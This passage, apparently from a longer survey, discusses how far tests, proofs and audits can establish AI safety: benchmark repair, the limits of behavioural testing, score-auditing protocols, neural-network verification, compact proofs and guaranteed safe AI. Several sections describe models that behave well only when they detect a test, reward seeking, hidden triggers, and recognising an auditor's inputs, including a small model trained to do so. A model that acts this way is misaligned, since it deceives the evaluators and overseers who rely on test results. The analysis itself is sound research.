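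In one case, the altered test required a plotting function to raise an error. The Lean specification couldn't represent errors, so the connector always returned "fails". Lean accepted the proof, and the verdict happened to be right, but the connector would have reported a conflict regardless of what the test required. All 60 certificates came from tasks with real conflicts, so the audit can't show how often SpecGuard certifies a conflict that doesn't exist.

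Another reason for caution is that in 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerns something the description doesn't settle. For example, one description is about stacking matrices, but the altered test is about multiplying them. The right answer there is "inconclusive", which SpecGuard gave. Across all 51 tasks, however, GPT-5.6 Sol produced certificates in 32% of runs. In those runs, the missing requirement must have come from the existing code or the model's own assumptions rather than the stated intent.

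Biyani and Dvijotham traced 99 wrong verdicts to their causes and found that 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification and none from Lean's proof checking. On 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard certified eight, detected one more without a proof, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. It is therefore a useful filter for benchmark builders, who can manually check the tasks it flags. A task it clears may still be impossible, because a "no conflict" verdict doesn't prove that a solution exists.

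### What finite testing can't identify

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that even if every task were repaired and every answer scored correctly, benchmark results couldn't identify a model's aims if the model can detect signs that it is being tested.

In his formal version, θ stands for a hypothesis about what the model is like inside, such as "follows the safety rules everywhere" or "follows them when a test seems likely". Each hypothesis determines how likely the model is to give any reply a, given the conversation so far, h, and a cue z that is correlated with testing. The cue could be a typical phrase in the instructions or the format of the questions. The theorem makes these assumptions:

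- The tests can reach only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on the cue.
- At least two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on everything the tests can reach and disagree elsewhere.

Agreement under testing means that

π_θ(a | h, z) = π_θ′(a | h, z)

for every conversation h that the tests can reach and every cue z present during them. The proof is then short. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies, averaged over the cues. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so every possible test result is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and repeating the tests a million times won't change it.

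The argument depends almost entirely on the last assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Two models could agree on a finite set of conversations and differ elsewhere even if neither could recognise a test. Test awareness makes such a pair more plausible. To pass without a cue that it is being tested, a badly behaved model would have to misbehave only on inputs that the testers happened to miss, whereas a model that detects a cue can behave well on any test that carries it and badly on otherwise identical requests.

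Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Visible guardrails always mark the safe bridge during testing but appear only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it only when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%.

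He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions told it that it was being evaluated and another when they told it that it was in ordinary use. It did so perfectly on new prompts. When he reworded those statements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of cases and often gave no valid label. The experiment shows that about 1,500 examples are enough to make such a model.

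Santos-Grueiro takes this as an answer to people who expect training to favour simpler models without hidden conditions. It answers them only partly, because he trained the condition in directly and so didn't test whether one would arise without such training. The Anthropic experiment on reward seeking is more relevant to that question, since its model appeared aligned unless it had a clear grader to satisfy, and nobody had given it examples of switching.

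Several things would weaken the result. Testers could remove the cues, for instance by testing on requests that look exactly like real use. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how far behaviour can then differ:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of reply, and I is the amount of information the cue carries about which of the two is happening. If I is zero, so is V, but the limit on V rises quickly as I increases. With only 3% of the information the model would need to be certain (I ≈ 0.02 nats), the probability of a harmful reply could still differ by up to 20 percentage points.

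Developers could also find reasons to think that their training method rarely produces deceptive models, which would make deception less probable before any test. Or they could examine the model's internal activity, which may differ between two models that give identical replies. Santos-Grueiro favours this last approach, though he doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for guarantees.

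He also acknowledges that tests still expose many bad models, and that good behaviour in a test doesn't imply deception. Evidence in most fields doesn't identify one hypothesis with certainty either. A good test record can raise the probability that a model is desirable because it rules out the many models that would have failed, but it doesn't rule out those that would have passed for the wrong reasons.

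### Replacing tests with proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require a machine-checked proof with each program, mainly because tests sample only a few inputs. The standard binary search in Java's library had a fault for nearly a decade. It added two positions before halving the sum, and the sum overflowed for very large arrays. Nobody's tests used an array that big. A specification covering every array would have exposed the fault.

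To measure how far models were from meeting such a requirement, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for two Lean benchmarks. If a program passed its tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 attempts to prove it wrong. On VERINA's 189 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 29 of its programs correct. Another 113 passed the tests but were not proved correct or wrong, 10 failed the tests, and 37 didn't compile.

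The models didn't prove any passing program wrong, so the experiment gives no evidence that incorrect programs pass VERINA's tests. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the 113 programs are probably correct, but they object that users have no proof of this.

Amrollahi and colleagues' better evidence comes from six real faults in SWE-bench projects that the existing tests had missed. They chose these cases for clarity from about twenty attempts. One fault is in a function that should produce only derangements, which are rearrangements of a list in which no entry keeps its place. The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. For the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved. A short Lean specification rules this out for every list, and the repaired code meets it, but so would a function that rejected every candidate.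 Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately kept the specifications narrow to isolate one fault in each, so a benchmark would need fuller ones.

Requiring proofs would remove one source of error, the sampling of inputs within each task. Error from the sampling of tasks would remain, and the faults that OpenAI found would remain in a different form. A test that requires a particular function name corresponds to a specification that is too strong, and a lax test corresponds to one that is too weak. The audit of CLEVER found arguable errors in half of the benchmark's specifications, while OpenAI estimated that 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were faulty. The audits used different standards, but they give no reason to think that proof-based benchmarks so far have better task definitions.

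Requiring proofs also changes what the score measures, because a correct program without a proof counts as a failure. A model that programs well but proves badly therefore gets a low score. This would have seriously distorted the scores of the models that Amrollahi and colleagues tested. It matters less now, at least on small tasks, because Serbanuta and colleagues obtained many proofs from Claude Opus 5.5.

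Amrollahi and colleagues propose that benchmarks include tasks with proofs, without abandoning tests. That seems right for assessing whether a model's answers are correct. But a proof adds little to a passing test as evidence about the model's method or aims, since proofs and tests both concern only the finished program.

### Proving that a reported score is true

The company that reports a benchmark score usually owns the model and benefits from a high score. An outside auditor could check the score by repeating the whole evaluation, but this gets expensive when people have to judge each answer. Couteau and colleagues design interactive proofs in which the owner does most of the work and the auditor checks a small part of it.

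The simplest version is a spot check. Suppose the owner claims a success rate of 90%. The auditor draws 2,500 fresh inputs, and the owner runs the model on all of them and reports which answers were acceptable. To raise the result by two percentage points, the owner would have to lie about at least 50 answers. The auditor picks 150 at random and evaluates them independently. The chance of missing every lie is about

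0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048,

so the auditor catches the owner about 95% of the time with 150 evaluations instead of 2,500. If g is the size of the error that the auditor wants to detect, the owner's work grows in proportion to 1/g² and the auditor's only to 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no such protocol can do fundamentally better, and they design others that need less communication.

The auditor has less work to do in judging answers. But if the inputs come from real users, the auditor must still collect a number of fresh ones proportional to 1/g², and the owner can't help reduce that number. A public program that generates artificial inputs removes the need to collect real ones, but the proof then covers performance on the artificial inputs. It applies to real use only to the extent that the artificial inputs have the same distribution as real ones.

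Raters may also disagree in good faith. Suppose the owner's and the auditor's raters give opposite verdicts on 2% of answers and agree on the rest. The protocols then work only for errors larger than four percentage points, twice the rate of disagreement. Raters often disagree more on questions of safety or ethics, so the smallest error an auditor can detect there may be too large for the audit to be useful.

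These proofs are statistical, unlike an accuracy bound proved from the model's weights, and they assume that the owner can't change the model once the audit begins. Within those limits, they remove the need to trust the company's arithmetic, which helps regulators and customers who rely on the score. The method works for any scoring rule, including a bad one, so an auditor could confirm that a model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro even though the total includes the broken tasks. A model could also recognise the auditor's inputs and behave differently than it does in ordinary use, so even a correctly computed score might not describe its ordinary behaviour.

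## Proofs about the trained network itself

A theorem about a model's weights would largely avoid step 4, the inference from proved programs to the model's conduct elsewhere. There are two main lines of work on such theorems. Neural-network verification proves narrow facts, usually about how a network behaves on inputs close to a given one, and can handle some networks with over a hundred million weights. Compact proofs give a lower bound on a network's accuracy across all its inputs, but so far only for toy networks.

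### What network verifiers prove

Image classifiers have a well-known weakness: a change too small for a person to notice can alter the label. Suppose a network gives a picture x₀ a score for every possible label, and label c gets the highest. Local robustness is the claim that no small change makes another label win:

for every picture x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every label j other than c.

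A typical ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture can only rise or fall by one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible pictures, far too many to test.

A verifier therefore calculates with ranges of values. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and output a + b. Suppose the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, but adding these ranges only shows that the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the input range at 0. If x ≥ 0, then b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then a is 0 and the output is also at most 1. These cases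 cover every allowed input, so the output never exceeds 1.5.

The best tools combine tighter ranges with this kind of splitting. In the worst case every neuron needs a split, and n neurons give 2ⁿ cases. Most splits are unnecessary in practice, but this isn't guaranteed, and a verifier may run out of time even on a small network.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, up from seven in the previous year's table (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 94% of the main track's 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

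Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8, and it beat tools that other groups had been refining for years.

The problems behind the 94% figure vary a lot in difficulty, and a deliberately simple tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline solved 46%. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and in some of these only one pixel of the image may change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, appear in much smaller versions. The two in the main vision-transformer benchmark have about 70,000 weights each and label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Their makers shrank them because transformers are hard to verify.

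Verification of small networks has progressed. One old benchmark uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The verification competition now allows 116 seconds per property.

However, a verdict from one of these tools is weaker than an accepted Lean proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that no counterexample exists, people have to trust the tool, because the competition doesn't yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues name that as a long-term goal. For now, the rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, and one benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, which had one, had at least one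 result that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds after each operation. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get a different label depending on the order of the additions. In 2026 the organisers began to check counterexamples against the exact input limits. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

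Even perfect robustness covers little of what people want from a classifier, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. One network trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, with a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Training a network of the same design to resist changes of up to 8/255 reduced ordinary accuracy to 57.2% and certified accuracy to 35.5%. These figures have a sampling error of about one percentage point, because each proof covers only small changes to one picture and the test pictures are a sample.

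The competition has one benchmark about chatbots, which shows how far this work is from a theorem about a language model. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights then classifies the list. To make a problem, researchers reword a sentence in several ways and take the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier must show that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. The theorem doesn't apply if a user's wording falls outside the box. The theorem also doesn't cover the language model, which does the difficult part of the task.

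### A bound over every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aimed to prove a theorem about a network's overall performance. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, which is almost the task of the list program that opened this discussion. Each had one layer and, by the dimensions in the paper, about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs.

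The theorem they wanted has the form

average score over all inputs ≥ b,

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proof has two parts. One is a program, the verifier, that takes the weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights whatever, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. Running the verifier on a particular network completes the proof for that network, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

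The simplest verifier finds the model's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, which takes about 140 trillion operations. This method quickly becomes impractical for longer lists, since there would be about 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten numbers.

Gross and colleagues had to know how the network worked to find a shorter proof. They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. In these transformers, attention gives each of the four numbers a share of influence over the output. The shares add up to 1, and on average a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number that is smaller by 1. In the list [25, 29, 27, 22], 29 gets about 92% of the attention. In [28, 28, 28, 29], it still gets about 53%. Another part of the network then takes whatever got the attention and copies it to the output,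 and the remaining parts have little effect.

This explanation lets a verifier skip most of the inputs. In the list [12, 7, 30, 25], the last number needs separate treatment because the network gives its answer from that position. If the network is right on every list made from 30, 25 and copies of 12, and on every list made from 30, 25 and copies of 7, then it must also be right on the mixture. This is roughly because attention produces a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst of the things averaged. The verifier therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

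A still shorter proof relies on the finding that much smaller numbers get very little attention. The verifier uses the most harmful value in each part of the calculation instead of checking each of these numbers separately. If the answer is still right, the network is right on every list in that group. If not, the proof has to count the whole group as wrong, although the network may get most of it right.

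| Proof | Operations, to the nearest power of 2 | Accuracy proved, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than the one in the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further reduces the proven accuracy steeply. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and some of the cruder ones proved an accuracy of practically zero.

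The averaging trick in the last row shows how much the proven accuracy can depend on the details of the proof. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. When y = 0 the parts are 0 and 10, and when y = 1 they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A verifier that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses a different y for each part. The trick moves the average of the second part at each y into the first part before taking the minimums, which gives the correct answer of 10. In the real networks, it doubled the accuracy that the proof could establish without changing the networks.

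### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues counted the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation behind a proof were correct. The count was about 2³⁰ for the exhaustive proof, one for each of 64 output scores on each of 2²⁴ inputs, and between about 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the shorter proofs. Across their strategies, shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers to look up. With proof length fixed, they could prove higher accuracy for networks whose attention fitted the simple explanation more closely.

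So a proof that is both short and tight is evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really does. Both properties are necessary, because trying every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the network, and a verifier that always returns 0 is short but gives a useless bound.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to an unresolved disagreement between two earlier papers. Both papers had studied small networks that learn to combine shuffles of five objects. Given two shuffles, the network must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, and so 14,400 pairs. Both papers had evidence from the weights, but one concluded that the networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them, while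 the other concluded that they sort shuffles into overlapping families called cosets.

Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation that accounts for both sets of observations, and built a verifier that takes the explanation as an input along with the weights. It first constructs an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of shuffles it then compares two quantities:

the least by which the right answer leads in the ideal network, and the most by which the real network's scores can differ from the ideal one's.

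If the lead is larger, the real network must also be right on that pair. The proved accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test. The method is fast because, under the new explanation, the ideal network has the same lead on every pair, so a single run gives the lead for all 14,400.

They require the bound to be valid whatever explanation someone supplies. A false explanation can make the bound poor but not invalid, so people can accept explanations from anyone, just as the consumer in Necula's scheme can accept a stranger's proof.

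Using the new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time that trying every pair would take. They could prove nothing for about half of the networks with the new explanation, or for any network with the coset explanation. When they examined the new explanation's failures, they found that many of those networks did depart from it, even though all of them had the features that the two earlier papers described. They learned from the failed proofs that they didn't understand about half of their networks, which they might otherwise have missed.

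They also repeated a more common test, in which researchers alter parts of the network and check whether its performance changes as expected under the explanation. The results were similar even for a network in which the coset explanation couldn't be right. A tight bound is therefore much stronger support for an explanation than passing that test. A failed bound is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been wasteful, as the averaging trick shows. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset explanation is partly right, although its bound was zero.

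*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines the two lines of research. It uses network verifiers to find circuits, small parts of a vision model responsible for a particular behaviour, and to prove that a circuit agrees with the whole model throughout a region of inputs. Another approach is to change the network instead of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues about fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. That might shrink the unexplained remainder, but the theorem would then be about the altered network, and developers would have to check whether that network still performed as well.

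Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science and considered compact proofs a promising one. Jaburi had worked on the shuffling paper, so their verdict isn't neutral, but they also say that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

### Why small errors ruin the bound

The obstacle that Gross and colleagues stress is what they call compounding structureless noise. No explanation fits a trained network exactly. Each matrix of weights is the sum of a simple part that the explanation covers and a small leftover. Write A, B and C for the simple parts of three matrices and a, b and c for the leftovers. When the network multiplies the matrices, the result is

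(A + a)(B + b)(C + c) = ABC + aBC + AbC + ABc + terms with two or more leftovers.

The explanation covers ABC. For a term such as aBC, a short proof uses only the size of a, so it must assume that a points in the direction that B and C magnify most. It must make a similar worst-case assumption about every other term. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention scores one by one in this way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

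Proven accuracy bounds often fall to zero, rather than by a few points, because a worst-case proof must allow for every small error pushing in the same direction. Suppose an output score is the sum of 1,000 terms, each off by at most 0.01. If all the errors have the same sign, the score is off by as much as 10. If the signs are random and independent, the typical error is about √1000 × 0.01, or 0.32. If the right answer usually leads by 2, the network will hardly ever make a mistake, but a worst-case proof can't establish that it is right on any input where the lead is 2.

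Extra layers make the worst-case error larger, because each layer works on the output of the one before. If every layer could magnify an error tenfold in the worst case, six layers could magnify it a million times. Multiplying everything out would give the true error, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a real network don't build up.

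### What an accuracy bound adds to a score

A proven accuracy bound covers every input in the stated distribution, so it doesn't have the sampling error of a benchmark score. People still have to ask whether the distribution and the scoring rule are the right ones, which is a question of construct validity that benchmarks also raise.

The four-number networks show how much the input distribution can matter. An accuracy of 99.92% over all 16,777,216 lists allows about 13,400 wrong answers. Only 2,401 lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so a network could get every one of them wrong and still have that accuracy. Someone who used it to find the highest of four ratings from 0 to 6 would have no guarantee of accuracy. This failure is plausible because Gross and colleagues, in explaining how their networks work, found that the copying part becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7,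 a weakness that can't be seen from the accuracy figure.

The scoring rule is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but not when it is to give a helpful answer. If someone wrote a rule that rewarded flattery, the same method could prove that a model flatters its users 95% of the time.

Still, proofs about weights have two advantages over test scores. One is that a theorem about the weights, unlike the tests in Santos-Grueiro's argument, can cover inputs that nobody will ever run, including those without any sign of a test. This matters for models that behave well only when they detect a test. But a proof of average accuracy isn't enough, because a model that misbehaves only when it sees a rare phrase could have a proved accuracy of 99.99%, with all its bad behaviour in the remaining 0.01%. To rule out such a model, the theorem would have to hold for every input,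 and the bounds so far are nowhere near that.

The other advantage is that a short, tight proof is evidence for a specific account of how the model works, which developers can compare with the one in their training goal. This evidence may be more useful than the accuracy figure for judging whether a model is desirable.

### Whether any of this can grow

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing Python programs, likes formal verification and wants it to be part of safety work, but he argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than the tools can usefully handle. He adds that anyone who treats the computer's rounded numbers as real numbers will reach irrelevant conclusions, because actual models have numerical bugs.

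The point about size seems right for now. The largest network in the 2026 competition is within a factor of a hundred of the size of a small language model, but the claims there concern only tiny changes to a picture. For claims about overall accuracy, the gap is a factor of several hundred thousand, from 8,300 weights to a few billion. The point about rounding is too strong. A proof can treat rounding as another small error, and Gross and colleagues describe how to account for it. The conclusion still holds if the right answer leads by much more than rounding could change. In a worst-case proof about a deep network, though, rounding errors build up as other errors do.

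Some people who work on formal methods for AI security have given up on proofs about weights because of the computation required, which grew only a little more slowly than the cube of the network's size even in the toy example. For a vocabulary of v words and an input of k words, the main term in the number of operations for the best short proofs is v²k². With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an input of 1,000 words, that comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern graphics processor could do in minutes. But the formula applies to one layer that does one simple task, after people have worked out how it does it. A language model has dozens of layers and includes components that the toy networks lacked, and nobody has come close to fully explaining one.

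AI systems might speed up the search for explanations. Vibecheck shows that they can already build a strong verifier with some human guidance, and nobody would have to trust the system that wrote an explanation, because a false explanation can't produce a false bound. AI systems wouldn't help with errors that have no short explanation.

For those errors, Gross and colleagues suggest using heuristic estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case bounds. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has pursued this idea. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), its founder Paul Christiano, with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposed treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In the example of the 1,000 terms, this would lower the estimated error from 10 to about 0.32, which implies that an answer with a lead of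 2 is almost always right. If someone later noticed that half the errors tend to have the same sign, they would revise the estimate.

This would probably give sensible figures for much larger networks than proofs can reach. But the estimates are most likely to be wrong where safety is at stake. If training has given a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and the explanation misses that pattern in the weights, the presumption of independence would count it as noise. A worst-case proof would fail to give a good bound for such a model, which is at least a warning. People who rely on a heuristic estimate have to trust that nobody has overlooked anything important.

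Hatfield-Dodds has two other objections, which would apply even if weights became easy to reason about. The first is to the plan to use AI to write formally verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He favours the software, but expects people to build learned systems anyway because they will remain better at what they do best. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that out. His second objection is to proofs about what a system does to its surroundings, because he thinks they still leave someone to show that the world model matches reality. He cites a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

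## Proofs about a system's effects in the world

A theorem about a network's weights relates its inputs to its outputs. People usually care more about the effects of those outputs, such as whether a car hits someone or a hospital runs out of a drug. To prove anything about these effects, they need a mathematical description of the world outside the computer, and people who make the boldest claims for proof assume they can get one. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for example, have argued that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible.

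### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme, which has three parts.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The state of the surroundings and an output of the AI system | What could happen next, often with probabilities |
| Safety specification | A course of events, described in the model's terms | Whether it is acceptable |
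| Verifier | The AI system or one of its outputs, the world model and the specification | A certificate, or at least a limit on the probability of a violation |

The certificate states that

for every situation that the world model W allows, P_W(the system's effects violate the specification) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk that people have agreed to accept. For an absolute guarantee, δ is 0. The subscript W marks this as a probability within the model. If the model has no icy roads, the certificate can be valid and the car can still slide into a wall.

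The scheme doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, which matters because nobody can reason about the weights of a large network. The verifier can check each action the AI proposes and block any it can't certify, much as Necula's consumer checks code from an untrusted source.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible world models, verifiers and specifications. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody understands, to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. Verification ranges from casual testing to a proof short enough for people to read. Nobody knows how to write the top grade of specification, which would encode everything humans might want in every context.

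### A self-driving car

Suppose a self-driving car follows another car, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the specification is that they never touch. The world model contains ordinary mechanics and the following assumptions. The self-driving car reacts within half a second, holding its speed until then, and its brakes slow it by at least 6 m/s². The car in front never reverses and never brakes harder than 8 m/s².

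At worst, the self-driving car travels 10 metres before it reacts and 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres while braking. The car in front travels at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops. The cars therefore can't touch if the gap at the start is more than

10 + 33.3 − 25 ≈ 18.3 metres.

The full-braking case covers every way the driver in front might behave within the model, because anything gentler leaves that car further ahead at every moment. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people this way in general. The model allows a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting what a person will do, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

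The theorem rules out collisions caused by following too closely or braking too late, even at combinations of speed and braking that no test drive produced. Other accidents can still happen if an assumption is false.

| Assumption | Accident that the theorem doesn't exclude |
|---|---|
| The sensors report the gap and the speeds correctly | The car fails to recognise a lorry because of its unusual paint |
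| The brakes achieve 6 m/s² | The car slides on ice |
| The car reacts within half a second | A processor fault delays the braking command |
| The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² or less | The car in front hits a wall and stops almost at once |
| Nothing enters the gap | Another driver cuts in, or a child runs into the road |

With a gap of 20 metres, which the theorem permits, the self-driving car would be travelling at about 60 km/h when it hit the car that had struck the wall.

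*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay defending the approach, describes how engineers could build a full system this way. They would start with a verified operating-system kernel and estimate the sensors' failure rates using ordinary reliability engineering. The car would follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal rules for not causing accidents. A neural network could still drive, but simple verified code would block any command that broke the rules. Engineers would not have to formally define what a pedestrian looks like, because the rules apply to the car's movements and errors in recognising objects count towards the sensors' failure rate.

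If every car follows such rules and the sensors are accurate, none of them causes a crash. But the guarantee is about blame as much as harm. The essay accepts that a negligent driver can still hit the car and that its safety claim doesn't cover pedestrians who step out where they shouldn't, and notes that we don't blame human drivers for such accidents either. That seems fair as a legal standard, but a careful driver slows down near a school because children do step out, and parents would want the car to do the same.

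### What the proof adds to testing

If a theorem rules out a crash whenever the assumptions hold, then

P(crash) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails).

The proof turns a question about crashes into a question about assumptions, which people still have to answer by observation. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Take one step per second and an error rate of one in 10,000. For an hour's drive,

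0.9999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

so an absolute guarantee within the model becomes a 70% guarantee on the road. The true figure would probably be much higher, since most errors in a model don't cause crashes, but the proof can't establish that.

To guarantee 99.9% for the hour, ε must be no more than about one in 3.6 million. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, supporting that would take about 3,000 hours of driving without a model error. But 3,000 hours without a crash would support the same 99.9% directly, without a proof. The proof is therefore worth having only if people can test its assumptions more easily than they can test for crashes, as they often can. For example, engineers can test brakes on a rig thousands of times without endangering anyone. When they change the driving software, the old crash record may no longer apply, but the brake data still do, so the engineers need only prove the new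 software safe under the same assumptions.

The assumptions can also become less accurate with time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that as people get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. If drivers learn that the car always gives way, more of them will cut in. The proposal therefore includes monitoring for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions, because switching off a moving car isn't safe.

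### Dickson's objections

The car example favours proof because mechanics is well understood and traffic has rules. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the approach won't produce strong guarantees in the near term against the AI threats people worry about most, such as engineered viruses and mass disinformation. He accepts that verification works on code, and NASA used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by an analysis he cites, software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

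He also observes that no engineered system today comes with a proof about its physical behaviour. A partial exception is ACAS X, which warns aircraft of collisions. In 2015 researchers published proofs about parts of it, assuming that the aircraft follow its advice and nothing mechanical fails. This guarantee is conditional, as in the car example, and Dickson is right that it is weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests.

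His first premise is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. Omohundro replied that physics does have such a set for everyday purposes. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything people ordinarily experience, up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve fewer than 10 electronvolts, well within that range.

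Even if Carroll is right, the laws are no use in a proof unless someone can calculate with them. Nobody can work out from particle physics how a drug affects a liver. Engineers use separate approximations for fluids, metals and circuits, and check them by experiment. Omohundro accepts this layering, but it makes the proof depend on the approximations.

He has a better reply to the idea that a proof would need a simulation of the whole system over time. For a weight on a spring, with mass m, stiffness k, position x and speed v, the energy

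E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes if there is no friction. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. That is a limit on the weight's position for all time, and nobody had to simulate anything. Engineers look for similar quantities in power grids and aircraft. Simple models of epidemics have them too, but a limit proved from such a model is only as reliable as the model's account of how people catch and spread the disease.

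### DNA machines and missing data

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating several years of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adding that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

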